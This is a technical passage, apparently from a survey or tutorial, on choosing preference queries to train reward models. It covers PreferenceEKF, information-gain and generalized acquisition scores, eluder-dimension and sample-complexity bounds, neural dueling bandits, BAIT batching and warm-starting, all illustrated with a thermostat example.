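A chain that samples all the weights would cover every basin if it ran long enough, but to move between basins it has to cross regions of very low probability. In the example with two ratings, the density on the ridge next to the best fit is about 590 times lower than at the fit, and the density on the ridge next to the plateau is more than 100,000 times lower than on the plateau. A chain that takes small steps would rarely cross either ridge. In one dimension it can try large jumps, but in a network almost every large jump lands on weights that fit badly. Fort and colleagues cite evidence that popular samplers for neural networks may also stay in one mode. Starting several chains from different fits helps, though the number of chains in each basin then reflects the starting points, as it does in an ensemble.

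### PreferenceEKF

Zhou and Biyik's own method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a normal distribution over the network's weights, restricted to a small set of directions, and updates it after every answer. It updates with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Here the weights take the place of the object's position, and each comparison is a measurement.

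1. **Find the directions.** Train the network on the 8 starting comparisons for 420 steps. Discard the first 20 sets of weights and keep every second one after that, which leaves 200. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which these weights varied, gives a matrix A with 200 columns.
2. **Set the starting belief.** Write the weights as θ = Az + θ₀, where θ₀ is the end of the training run and z has 200 entries. The belief about z starts as a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.07 in every direction.
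3. **Choose a question.** Draw 100 values of z, turn each into a network and ask the question with the highest information gain.
4. **Update the belief.** Let p be the predicted probability that a wins, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Let h be the vector of slopes of p with respect to z, which equals βp(1 − p) times the slopes of the reward difference. The mean μ and covariance Σ change as follows:

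K = Σh / (hᵀΣh + V)

μ ← μ + K(y − p)

Σ ← Σ − KhᵀΣ

K determines how far the answer moves the mean, and V is the assumed variance of the noise in an answer. Before each update, the method adds 0.0001 to every variance so that new answers can always change the belief. It also repeats the linear approximation five times per answer, each time around the latest estimate.

The covariance matrix has 40,000 entries, far fewer than a matrix covering all the network's weights would have. The filter updates using only the newest answer, so it never retrains on the old ones.

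The filter treats a yes-or-no answer as a number with normal noise of fixed variance, which Zhou and Biyik set at V = 0.07. The true variance of a coin-flip answer is 0.25, so the filter treats such an answer as several times more informative than it is. A surprising answer also barely moves the mean, because the factor p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This weakness of squared error on choice probabilities, described earlier, makes a confident mistake hard to correct. Zhou and Biyik report that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings. Too much prior variance with too little answer noise made the model overfit after a few questions, and the reverse made it hardly learn.

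### Results on twelve tasks

The 12 tasks covered simulated walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and maze navigation. The pool for each task contained 150,000 pairs of short movements, and the test used 3,000 other pairs. Simulated people gave the wrong answer to roughly 5 to 15% of questions.

PreferenceEKF predicted the test answers about as well as last-layer sampling and better than the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation. It drew 100 candidates while the ensemble had five, but it still came out ahead when every method used five. Its predicted probabilities also matched the actual frequencies well. It had the lowest calibration error of the five methods on one walking task, and diagrams covering all 12 tasks show it and last-layer sampling as the best calibrated.

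The filter was also much faster. A run with 60 chosen questions took 12 minutes, about a fifth of the time the ensemble needed. The Laplace approximation took almost six hours, and last-layer sampling took 13 hours. Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that this comparison favours their method, because the others retrained on all the answers each time. But when they limited the other methods' training to the amount of computation the filter used, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace models failed to learn the preferences at all. Last-layer sampling still learned them, though more slowly than the filter.

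Of the three query scores compared, information gain was the only one that matched or beat random querying for all five methods. Questions chosen by disagreement or entropy did not beat random ones for either PreferenceEKF or last-layer sampling, the two methods that predicted best. On one pen task and one maze task, PreferenceEKF did much worse with disagreement than with random querying.

This fits the thermostat example, where both entropy and vote counting gave top scores to useless questions. But in an earlier experiment by Clarke, which used an ensemble of five reward networks for balancing a pole on a cart, none of four scores did significantly better than choosing questions at random. Clarke suspects that the task was too easy, since about 30 answers were enough to solve it.

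### What a single Gaussian cannot represent

PreferenceEKF uses a normal distribution, which has only one peak, so it cannot give high probability to two separate explanations and low probability to everything between them. Zhou and Biyik raise this limitation mainly for groups of annotators with different preferences. They also say more generally that a neural network's posterior can have many peaks, which are hard to capture with either a Laplace approximation or an extended Kalman filter.

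They did not test whether this makes the filter miss useful questions when one person's answers fit two distant minima. The thermostat example suggests that it could. Once the filter had settled near 23 °C, all its candidates would predict the same choice between 23 and 28 °C, so that question would score close to zero. If the person were asked anyway and picked 28 °C, the filter's estimate would hardly change, because the slope of the prediction is close to zero.

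The choice of directions may add to the problem. PreferenceEKF takes them from a single training run. One of the normal distributions that Fort and colleagues tested similarly used directions from a single run, and its samples stayed close to that run's predictions. The comparison is imperfect because PreferenceEKF's filter keeps learning and can move away from where it started. Zhou and Biyik also tried random directions, which need no starting comparisons. With enough random directions, the method worked about as well, but the belief over them still has one peak.

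A natural extension would be to run several filters from separately trained networks and pool their candidates. One filter takes a fifth of the ensemble's running time, so five would take about as long as one ensemble. The two lines of evidence suggest this extension, but the experiments above do not test it.

### Learning behaviour instead of parameters

Zhou and Biyik also trained simulated robots on the learned rewards. The five methods differed clearly in how well they predicted answers, but the robots performed about equally well. Information gain includes any reduction in uncertainty about the parameters, whether or not it changes how the model is used.

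Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the engineer specify what matters. The engineer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how similarly two reward models w and w′ behave, for example whether they rank outcomes in the same order. Ideally, a question would increase the similarity between the learned reward and the true one. Since the true reward is unknown, Ellis and colleagues replace it with a second draw from the current belief. The best question is then the one after which two random candidates behave most alike, on average over the possible answers:

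score = Σ over answers q of E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

Each E is an average over candidates sampled from the belief before the question. Multiplying by P(q | w) gives more weight to candidates that made answer q more likely, so the engineer can use the same sample for every possible answer. If f is the logarithm of a candidate's probability after the answer, the score reduces to information gain.

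Suppose a building can offer only 23 to 28 °C, and the person's favourite temperature is equally likely to be 18, 21 or 28 °C. The best setting is 23 °C whether the favourite is 18 or 21 °C, so distinguishing between those two doesn't change the setting. Let f be 1 if two candidates lead to the same setting and 0 otherwise.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Chance that two candidates lead to the same setting |
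|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56% |
| 18 or 21 °C | 0.48 | 56% |
| 19 or 28 °C | 0.39 | 74% |

Information gain is higher for the question "18 or 21 °C?" than for "19 or 28 °C?", but the answer to the first would be useless for setting this thermostat.

Ellis and colleagues tested the idea by asking questions in one setting and using the learned reward in another. They tried three versions of f. The first compares predicted answers, the second compares reward functions after removing differences that do not affect the best behaviour, and the third compares the relative rewards of a set of outcomes. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon to feed a patient. The reward was minus the distance to an unknown goal position, so it was nonlinear in its parameters and had one peak, much like the thermostat's reward. The test used a different model of arm from the one shown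 in the questions. Over 100 runs, all three versions beat information gain on all three measures of similarity.

The version that compares predicted answers and the one that compares relative rewards also beat information gain in two tasks with linear rewards. One task was synthetic, and the other transferred a measure of writing quality from a veterinary forum to a philosophy forum. Ellis and colleagues did not test the third version on these tasks because it needs step-by-step data that they lack. In the forum task, the version that compares predicted answers did best even on the measure that another version was designed to improve, so the best f for choosing questions is not always the f used to measure success. Simulated people gave all the answers in these experiments, and about 95% of the answers agreed with the true reward.

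Ellis and colleagues also describe an earlier rule that works well when the candidates are far apart. It selects the two plausible rewards for which acting on the wrong one would lose the most reward. The person then compares the best outcome under one with the best outcome under the other. For favourites of 23 and 28 °C, the person chooses between those two temperatures. The rule requires finding the best outcome for any reward, which is easy for a short list of temperatures but can take a lot of computation for a robot's movements.

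Both rules depend on the set of candidates. Ellis and colleagues drew theirs from a Bayesian posterior over at most a few dozen parameters and left deep networks to future work. If all the candidates come from the same wrong basin, they already behave alike, so the score falsely indicates that there is nothing left to learn.

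## How many queries are needed

The number of answers needed to learn a reward model depends on which error the engineer wants to keep small and on what form the reward can take. For a single neuron, theorems show that a number of labels roughly proportional to the number of inputs is enough to limit the average error over a pool, but that finding the best option takes exponentially many labels in the worst case, whatever the method. Most of these results leave out constant factors, so they are more useful for estimating how the number of labels grows than for calculating the exact number needed.

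### The eluder dimension

Suppose the engineer collects exact ratings one at a time. After a few of them, some wrong reward function may still fit every answer to within a tolerance ε and yet be off by more than ε on the next outcome. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which this happens every time. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, write r* for the true reward and rᵢ for the wrong one at step i, and require

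|rᵢ(xᵢ) − r*(xᵢ)| > ε and Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (rᵢ(xⱼ) − r*(xⱼ))² ≤ ε²

They then take the longest sequence over all possible true rewards and all tolerances of at least ε.

In the single-peak example, suppose a person whose favourite temperature is 28 °C rates rooms at 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26 °C, in that order. Every rating is close to zero. Before each rating, the earlier ones are still consistent with the next room being at the favourite temperature, in which case its rating would be 1. The eluder dimension at ε = 0.5 is therefore at least five.

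A rating at 28 °C would have ruled out all five alternatives at once, so the order of the questions matters a great deal. Suppose a person accepts every temperature above some threshold, and there are 1,000 possible temperatures. Asking about them from coldest to hottest can take 1,000 questions, which is the eluder dimension, but a binary search needs about ten. A large eluder dimension means that a poor choice of questions can require many of them, even if a good choice would require few.

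The star number is a stricter measure because each wrong function must agree with the truth, within the tolerance, on all the other outcomes in the list, not just the earlier ones. For the thresholds, it is only 2. When it is large, reordering the questions doesn't help, because each wrong function can be detected at only one outcome in the list.

For a linear reward with d inputs and weights of length at most R, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(R/ε). With d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01 that is about 46, up to a constant. For one ReLU unit with a bias, Li and colleagues prove that both the star number and the eluder dimension are at least

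(R/4ε)^(d/2)

With the same values this is 25⁵, or about 9.8 million.

In the proof, the true reward is zero everywhere, and many outcomes lie on the surface of a sphere, no two too close together. For each outcome there is a ReLU unit that is positive there and zero at all the others, so a rating of zero at one outcome rules out only one unit. The number of such outcomes grows exponentially with d. The proof slightly overcounts them for very small ε, where the exponent should be (d − 1)/2 because a sphere's surface has one dimension fewer than the space around it. At the values above, a direct calculation still gives about 15 million.

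The eluder dimension is so large for the ReLU because part of the function is flat. If the slope of the neuron's function always lies between μ > 0 and L, the eluder dimension is at most of order d(L/μ)² log(RL/ε). This bound is still weak when the function is nearly flat somewhere. For a logistic function whose input ranges from −5 to 5, the factor (L/μ)² is about 1,400.

Nonlinearity alone does not mean that learning a reward takes many queries. For example, a reward could be +1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of switches in a particular subset are on. With 20 switches, the eluder dimension of these rewards is at most 20, even though writing them as an increasing function of a weighted sum of features takes at least 1,023 features.

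The single-peak model has flat regions too. If the room has ten settings instead of one, each from 0 to 10, the reward can fall away from one best combination in the same way. Five values per setting make 5¹⁰ combinations, which by coincidence is again 9.8 million. A sequence that runs through them all satisfies the definition at ε = 0.5.

### A small peak on flat ground

*Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2022) studies bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an option and sees its reward, to find the best one. It proves that for a reward made of a single ReLU unit, the number of queries needed in the worst case is at least of order ε^(−(d−2)), where ε is the accuracy. With ten inputs (d = 10) and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million, ignoring the constant. The result holds even when the algorithm knows the form of the reward and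 every rating is exact. The paper also bounds the eluder dimension, with an exponent of d − 1 instead of d/2, so the two papers give different rates, though both are exponential in d.

In their hard case, the options are directions in d-dimensional space, and the reward is max(0, θ·a − 0.9), which is zero unless the option a lies within about 26 degrees of the unknown direction θ. A rating of zero shows only that θ is not within that angle of a. The table shows how quickly random search becomes impractical as d grows.

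| Inputs | Share of options with any reward | Random queries for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 7 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 138 | 412 |
| 10 | 1 in 12,500 | 37,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 72 million | 215 million |

A cut-off closer to 1 makes the peak narrower and the search even longer. Replacing the ReLU with a strictly increasing function whose derivatives are bounded makes the problem tractable, because every rating then contains some information about which direction to search.

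Learning with a model that can represent needles (narrow peaks in the reward) can take many queries even when the true reward has none. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms pick the option with the highest reward that any model consistent with the answers so far would allow. Dong and colleagues show that if the true reward is linear but the algorithm considers all two-layer networks of width d, UCB needs exponentially many queries. Some network almost always fits the answers and has a high peak at an option that hasn't been queried, and querying that option rules out only a tiny share of the networks.

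### Settling for a local maximum

Since the best option can be out of reach, Dong and colleagues aim for a local maximum of the reward, an option that no small change improves. Their method, ViOlin, repeats three steps:

1. Fit a distribution over models to the rewards seen so far, and also to the reward's slope and curvature in random directions.
2. Pick the option with the highest average predicted reward.
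3. Measure the reward there, and estimate its slope and curvature from the rewards of options very close by.

If the models predict slope and curvature well, and the last option was not near a local maximum, the next option has a higher true reward. Over T rounds with a two-layer network, the total shortfall relative to the worst approximate local maximum grows at most roughly as T^(3/4). The bound on the average shortfall therefore falls roughly as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound does not depend on the number of inputs.

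This guarantee has two large gaps when the reward is learned from people. Where the reward is flat, every option counts as a local maximum, so in the needle example the method may stop at a reward of zero and still satisfy the theorem. The method also relies on exact rewards. With the thermostat's rating noise of 0.2, estimating one slope to a standard error of 0.1 from rooms 0.1 °C apart takes about 800 pairs of ratings. Dong and colleagues prove that with normally distributed noise, any method can need a number of samples proportional to d, even to reach a local maximum of a linear reward.

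The local maxima here are maxima of the reward over the options x, with the person's preferences fixed. They are a separate problem from the local minima that trap a fit, which are minima of the loss over the parameters θ, with the answers fixed. Either can occur without the other. The single-peak reward has one maximum over temperatures for every θ, yet two ratings gave its loss several minima. A weighted sum of fixed features can have many peaks over the options, yet its loss is convex. ViOlin's guarantee assumes a good learner, citing a proof that one exists, so it does not cover a search that stops at a bad fit.

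### One neuron from a linear number of labels

Far fewer queries are needed if the engineer only wants a low average error over a known pool. A single-index model, r(x) = f(w·x), is the single neuron described earlier, with a fixed function f and d weights w. The single-peak model has this form, with inputs (1, x), weights (−θ, 1) and f(z) = exp(−z²/2).

Gajjar, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Agnostic Active Learning of Single Index Models with Linear Sample Complexity*, choose the queries by leverage score. If the rows of a matrix X are the inputs of the n outcomes in the pool, outcome i has the score

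τᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

The score is between 0 and 1 and is high when few other outcomes resemble this one. The scores sum to at most d. The method then takes four steps:

1. Compute the score of every outcome in the pool.
2. Draw m outcomes at random, with replacement, each with probability pᵢ proportional to its score.
3. Collect their ratings.
4. Choose the w that minimises the squared error on the sample, with each rating weighted by 1/(m·pᵢ), plus a penalty of ε‖Xw‖².

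This method chooses all the questions before collecting any answers, so errors in the current fit can't affect the choice, as they can with the locally optimal designs described earlier.

Leverage-score sampling can need far fewer queries than uniform sampling when only a few outcomes in the pool are informative. Suppose ten of 10,000 outcomes each reveal a different one of ten weights, and the rest have inputs of zero. Leverage-score sampling draws only from those ten and takes about 29 draws on average to cover them all. Uniform sampling takes about 1,000 draws on average to find the first one.

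The theorem says that about d·L⁴/ε² labels are enough, apart from a constant and logarithms, where L is the steepest slope of f. With probability at least 99%, the fitted weights ŵ then satisfy

‖f(Xŵ) − y‖² ≤ C‖f(Xw*) − y‖² + ε‖Xw*‖²

Here y holds the ratings of the whole pool, most of which nobody collects, w* is the best possible weight vector and C is a constant. An earlier paper, *Active Learning for Single Neuron Models with Lipschitz Non-Linearities* (Gajjar, Hegde and Musco, 2022), needed a number of labels that grows as d². With d = 10, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the newer paper reduces the requirement from a million labels to a thousand. It also handles an unknown f, but its bound is then larger by a factor of about log²n.

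Unlike most of these results, this one holds even if no neuron matches the person's reward. The fit's error is still at most a constant C times the best neuron's error, plus the extra term. The best neuron's error includes the rating noise, so the bound never falls below C times the noise variance. C may be large, since one step of the proof alone allows a factor of 1,000.

The extra term can also be large, because it depends on the weighted sum w·x before f squashes it. For a thermostat with a favourite of 22 °C, it averages 11ε per temperature. By the formula, bringing that down to 0.01 takes more than 300,000 ratings, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas the earlier calculation for the single-peak model gave a squared error of about 0.004 with 11 ratings. The theorem has to cover the worst pool and the worst answers, and the thermostat is far from both. Leverage scores also aren't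 a good choice for the thermostat, because they make a rating at 18 or 28 °C three and a half times as likely as one at 23 °C, although most favourites lie well inside the range.

The theorem assumes that ŵ is an exact global minimiser of the penalised loss on the sample, and the proof relies on this. Gajjar and colleagues say that they do not analyse how to find the minimiser. Finding it can be hard, as the constructions of bad minima for single neurons show. If the search stops at a higher loss, the same proof gives a bound that is larger by a constant multiple of the excess loss.

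In the 2022 paper's experiments, Gajjar and colleagues avoided this problem where they could. With two inputs and a bias, they searched the weights by brute force to be sure of finding a true minimum. Leverage-score sampling beat uniform sampling on a pool of 100,000 simulated outcomes, most clearly with few labels. They then used gradient descent to fit neurons to quantities computed from differential equations, such as the largest swing of a driven oscillator. In these tests, with 55 polynomial features, leverage-score sampling cut the error almost tenfold across a wide range of sample sizes.

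For comparisons, the theorem covers only linear rewards, where the choice probability is a single-index model of the feature differences. If the reward is a neuron, the choice probability depends on two weighted sums, and Gajjar and colleagues leave models with several sums to future work.

### Neural dueling bandits

Other results cover comparisons and whole networks. In a contextual dueling bandit, each round has a context, such as a prompt, and a set of options called arms, such as possible responses. The algorithm shows a person two arms and learns which one they prefer.

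In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) train a network on the comparisons so far to predict each arm's reward, then use it to choose the next two arms to compare. The first arm has the highest predicted reward. The second maximises the predicted reward plus a bonus that grows with the uncertainty about how it compares with the first. Another version instead chooses the second arm by drawing a random value for each arm from a normal distribution with matching uncertainty and picking the highest. Both versions aim to keep the total shortfall of the arms shown low, which suits a doctor or a website that must serve people while learning.

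In that setting, the algorithm is given the contexts. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) let the algorithm choose the contexts as well as the arms. Their method, Neural-ADB, picks the context that contains the pair of arms whose difference in reward is most uncertain, and then picks the two arms as before. When the query budget runs out, it returns the arm with the highest predicted reward for each context. They cite a proof that drawing contexts uniformly at random can leave a shortfall in reward that never shrinks.

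The measure of success is the largest shortfall over all contexts, which is a demanding one. After T comparisons, Verma and colleagues bound it by a quantity of order √(d̃/T), apart from logarithms and constants. The effective dimension d̃ counts the directions in which the available pairs differ:

d̃ = log det((κ/λ)H + I)

H is the sum of the outer products of the feature differences over all pairs of arms in all rounds, λ is the penalty on the weights, and κ is the smallest slope of the choice curve. Each eigenvalue s of (κ/λ)H adds log(1 + s) to d̃. If ten eigenvalues are 1,000 and the other 4,000 are 0.001, d̃ is only about 73.

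For d̃ = 73, the rate alone would require 7,300 comparisons to reach a shortfall of 0.1. The hidden constant includes 1/κ, and this multiplies the number of comparisons by about 90 if rewards lie between −1 and 1. Because H includes every round, d̃ grows with T, and the bound shrinks to zero only if d̃ grows more slowly than T. The proof also divides by the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features. For a network with more weights than the pool has pairs, that eigenvalue is zero unless the analysis leaves out directions in which no pairs differ.

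### The wide-network assumption

The features in these formulas are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, computed at the random starting weights θ₀. If training moves the weights only slightly, the network's prediction is close to

h(x; θ₀) + g(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

where g is that gradient. This is linear in θ, with fixed features, so the fit has no bad local minima and the uncertainty formulas for linear rewards apply. The analysis covers a neural network only in so far as it behaves like a linear model.

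Very wide networks do behave this way. Verma and colleagues include an error term for the approximation. This term grows as the 4/3 power of the number of comparisons and shrinks with the network's width w only as w^(−1/6), ignoring a logarithmic factor. With a single hidden layer, 60 comparisons, λ = 1 and an unspecified constant set to 1, the network would need about 10³¹ units to bring the term down to 0.1.

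The Neural-ADB experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. The simulated people had one of three rewards, 10(x·θ)², 2sin(x·θ) or cos(3x·θ), and chose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Each problem had 20 inputs and ten arms. Over ten repeats, the optimistic version of Neural-ADB beat random selection and several earlier methods on average shortfall for all three rewards. On the largest shortfall, which the theorem bounds, it came first for the square and the sine but not for the cosine, which has the most peaks and troughs. The experiments fixed the weight of the uncertainty bonus at 1 instead of using the theorem's value. The results are evidence that the selection rule works on small simulated problems, but they don't test the theory, which requires far wider networks.

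### How the results fit together

One example shows how the goals differ. In their 2022 paper, Gajjar and colleagues consider a pool that contains every on–off setting of d switches. A single ReLU unit with a bias can give one setting a reward of 1 and all the others a reward of 0. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and 1,000 random queries have about a 0.1% chance of including the one with reward 1.

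Suppose the engineer sees only zeros and fits a model that predicts zero everywhere. The model's average squared error is only about one in a million, but its largest error is 1, and the option it recommends is almost certainly worthless. Leverage-score sampling does not prevent this outcome, which is consistent with its theorem because the extra term averages up to 86ε per setting here. Gajjar and colleagues show that removing the term would require a number of labels proportional to 2ᵈ.

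The bound for Neural-ADB guarantees a good option in every context, so it must fail here in some other way, probably because d̃ is large. Dong and colleagues argue, about an earlier neural bandit method, that no algorithm can find their needle with a moderate number of queries, so the effective dimension for those rewards should be exponential in d. Assuming a small d̃ therefore means assuming that the reward has no needles, or at least none that are unrelated to everything else in terms of the gradient features. Assuming smoothness instead is not enough, since the error rates given earlier for deep reward models also worsen rapidly as inputs are added.

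### Setting a label budget

For a reward model with a localized peak, it helps to split the query budget between finding the region around the peak and refining the fit within that region.

The first part depends on the share q of the pool that has a noticeable reward. The formula for the number of random starts, with q as the chance of success, also gives the number of random queries needed for a 95% chance of finding such an option. In the thermostat example, three of the eleven temperatures lie within a degree of a favourite of 22 °C and have rewards of at least 0.6, so ten ratings are enough. For the ten-input needle, the same formula gives 37,000 queries.

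For the second part, the earlier error formula for a well-specified model gives kσ²/e² ratings, where e is the typical reward error the engineer will accept. With σ = 0.2 and e = 0.05, that is 16 ratings per parameter. This estimate assumes that the fit is in the right basin and that the queries resemble the outcomes the model will be used on.

When the first part makes up most of the total, a better query score saves few queries, because the model can learn almost nothing until some answer differs from the rest. Asking the person to name one good option can save more. In the needle example, a single option with a reward above zero replaces the whole random search, and if ratings are exact, about ten more ratings near it are enough to work out all ten weights.

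## Running the query loop

An engineer who has a model, a fitting method and a query score still has to decide how many questions to ask before relying on the score, how many to ask at a time, where to start each new fit and when to stop. Each decision needs its own check, because the loop keeps running after a poor one and the training loss usually stays low.

### The first sample

The first fit determines which questions get high scores, so it should use answers from across the pool. If the true favourite is 25 °C, a favourite of 18.45 °C has a 23% chance of fitting the two ratings at 20 and 22 °C better than the truth does. If the engineer instead rates six rooms, spaced two degrees apart from 18 to 28 °C, the chance is below 0.1%.

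Even spacing becomes impractical with ten inputs, so the usual substitute is a random draw from the pool. Random draws also work for comparisons. If the favourite temperature is 25 °C, 27 of the 55 pairs of whole-degree temperatures include a room with a reward of at least 0.6, so six random pairs have a 98% chance of including at least one such room.

Deciding when to begin active selection is harder. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) reports that image classifiers with few labels learn most from typical examples, and that choosing uncertain ones helps only with larger labeling budgets. A common explanation is that networks estimate their own uncertainty badly when labels are scarce. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) describes SelectAL, which chooses between the two approaches by comparing simple versions of each with random selection at the current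 budget.

Clarke found signs of the same problem in reward models for the pole-balancing task. Adding 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50 should have lowered the average information gain, because the copies are uninformative once the person has judged one of them. Instead, the average was 0.16, compared with 0.06 in the ordinary pool. The copies hurt random querying but not active querying, so the information gain scores were still good enough to avoid obvious repeats. Based on an earlier experiment with images, Clarke expects such scores to be unreliable until the model has about 50 labels.

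The amount of data collected before active selection begins varies widely in published work, from 8 comparisons in Zhou and Biyik to 100 or 200 labels for classifiers, so checking the model is more useful than setting a fixed number. Active selection can begin once the model predicts answers to new, randomly chosen questions clearly better than chance and its probabilities are roughly right. If it begins too early, the selected questions cluster in one part of the pool, while models that fit the data equally well from other initializations still disagree about the rest.

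### Batches

Asking several questions before refitting saves time, but the top-ranked questions are often nearly identical. A query score usually changes smoothly between similar questions, so the neighbours of the best question score almost as well. If the thermostat's estimate is 23 °C and the pool contains every tenth of a degree, the ten ratings with the most Fisher information are at 21.8 to 22.2 °C and 23.8 to 24.2 °C.

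Adding up separate scores therefore overstates the value of a batch. When the favourite temperature is equally likely to be 23 or 28 °C, asking for a choice between rooms at those two temperatures gains 0.72 bits. Asking twice gains 0.89 bits in total, but adding the separate scores gives 1.45, which is more than the 1 bit there is to learn.

Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Gone Fishing*, avoid this with a method called BAIT, which scores each question in light of those already in the batch. It minimizes the trace that Fukumizu also used, Tr[M_pool M⁻¹], where M is the information from the selected questions and M_pool is the average information over the pool. To choose B questions, BAIT takes four steps:

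1. Compute the Fisher information of every question in the pool, treating only the network's last layer as uncertain.
2. Set M to the information from the questions already answered, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix so that M has an inverse.
3. Add the question that lowers the trace most, update M, and repeat until the batch has 2B questions.
4. Remove the question whose loss raises the trace least, and repeat until B remain.

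The queries vary because step 3 updates M. Suppose the peak height in the thermostat model is unknown, and the current estimate puts the peak at 23 °C with a height of 1. After one rating at 24 °C, a slightly higher peak slightly further from 24 °C would give the same predicted rating. A second rating at 24 °C can't separate these possibilities, but one at 22 °C can. With ratings at 22 and 24 °C, the typical standard error of the predicted rewards over the eleven rooms is 0.11. With ratings at 23 and 24 °C it is 0.14, and with two ratings at 24 °C it is unlimited.

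M_pool directs the questions towards what is common in the pool. In one simulation, each outcome had only one of 100 features, some far more common than others. Selection by the determinant cycled through all the features equally, while BAIT concentrated on the common ones and had a clearly lower error. Ash and colleagues did not test comparisons, but BAIT extends to them through the information formula given earlier, β²p(1 − p)ggᵀ.

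As noted earlier, an engineer can plan every rating in advance if the reward is linear. In Bayesian linear regression, suppose each weight has a normal prior with variance 1/λ, and φ(x) is the feature vector of outcome x. The expected squared error over the pool is then

σ² Tr[(Σ φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ + λσ²I)⁻¹ M_φ]

where the sum runs over the chosen outcomes and M_φ is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the pool. The formula contains no ratings, so the engineer can spend the whole budget on one batch. For convex problems such as logistic regression, Ash and colleagues cite a proof that two batches are close to optimal: a random one to get a first estimate, then one chosen with that estimate.

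A network's features change with every refit, so BAIT recomputes the information after each batch. Clarke also found that solving the pole-balancing task took more labels when questions were asked in batches of 10 than when they were asked one at a time. Clarke saw the same in a small grid world, although some conditions had only three to six runs. If refitting the reward model takes seconds but training a robot on it takes hours, the engineer can refit after every answer and retrain the robot only occasionally, as Clarke did.

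Refitting the model after half of a batch and rescoring the other half shows whether the batch is too repetitive. If the scores drop sharply, the remaining queries mostly repeat those already asked.

### Continuing the old fit or starting afresh

After each batch, the engineer can refit the model starting from the previous parameters or from random ones. Starting from the previous parameters is usually faster, but the fit can get stuck in an old local minimum. In the thermostat example with three ratings, a search continued from the old fit of 18.45 °C would stay there, while four random starts have about a 97% chance of finding the better fit near 25 °C. The engineer can detect this failure from the loss only by comparing the old fit with a fresh one.

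A network trained further from its earlier weights can also reach a very low training loss and still predict worse than one trained from random weights. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compares image classifiers trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it with classifiers trained on all of it from random weights. The table gives their accuracy on held-out images from CIFAR-10, with the same optimizer used for both.

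| Model | Fresh start | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The final training losses were similar. Logistic regression, which is convex, was hardly affected. For networks, the gap was larger when the first portion of the data was smaller, which is a concern for a loop that begins with a few dozen answers.

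Ash and Adams observed that when a network resumes training from its earlier weights, new examples produce much larger gradients than old ones. Their method, shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds a little noise before training resumes. When 1,000 images arrived at a time, multiplying by 0.6 gave the same accuracy as retraining from scratch, in less training time. The method suits network weights but not parameters that have a meaning of their own, such as θ in the thermostat model, where shrinking would just move the favourite temperature towards 18 °C.

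Later studies make continued training look more workable, but only with changes to the training method. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), penalties on the weights generally closed the gap with fresh training for small models but did not help a larger image network. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) found that plain continuation was slower and less accurate than a fresh start. When they combined shrink and perturb with changes to the penalty, the sampling of old examples and the learning rate, continuing matched fresh training with up to 2.7 times less computation.

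Within active learning, the difference is largest early on. *Deep Active Learning* (2024) reports that freshly initialized networks were about 4 percentage points more accurate in the second and third rounds, and that the gap then shrank to zero. In Clarke's experiment, which is the closest to the reward models discussed here, refitting from new random weights reduced the number of comparisons needed to solve the pole-balancing task, for both active and random querying.

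Continuing training from the previous round can preserve accuracy but make the predicted probabilities worse. In *Train Smarter, Not Harder*, Omar, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2026) tested three language encoders on six text-classification tasks, growing the training set from 200 to 1,000 labels in 25 rounds. Continuing took 33–41% less time than fitting the model afresh each round and ended with nearly the same classification score (macro-F1), but its average negative log-likelihood was 44–47% higher because its predictions were overconfident. Query scores depend on these probabilities, so overconfidence could lead to worse queries, though the study did not isolate that effect. Omar and colleagues recommend fitting afresh each round until the model stabilizes, then continuing from the previous round.

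No single way of continuing seems to work everywhere. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026) compared two and found that the better one depended on the task. With a small reward model and a few hundred labels, the safest course is still to treat the continued fit as one of several starts, as recommended earlier. The training losses and the predictions over the pool then show what to do:

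- If the continued fit has a clearly higher loss, it is stuck, and the engineer should discard it.
- If every fresh fit has a higher loss, the fresh searches have missed a good basin and need more starts.
- If the losses and predictions are similar, either fit will do.
- If the losses are similar but the predictions differ, both fits should stay as candidates for the query score.

### Chosen labels do not represent the pool

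When the engineer uses a score to choose questions, the average loss on the answers no longer measures the average loss over the pool. Suppose the true favourite is 22 °C, the fit is 22.3 °C and the engineer has asked only for ratings at 21 and 23 °C. Without rating noise, the typical reward error is 0.18 at those two temperatures but 0.08 over all eleven temperatures. The loss on chosen questions usually overstates the error over the pool because those questions are harder than average. It can also hide the error, as it did with the repeated ratings at 24 °C in the mirror-peak example.

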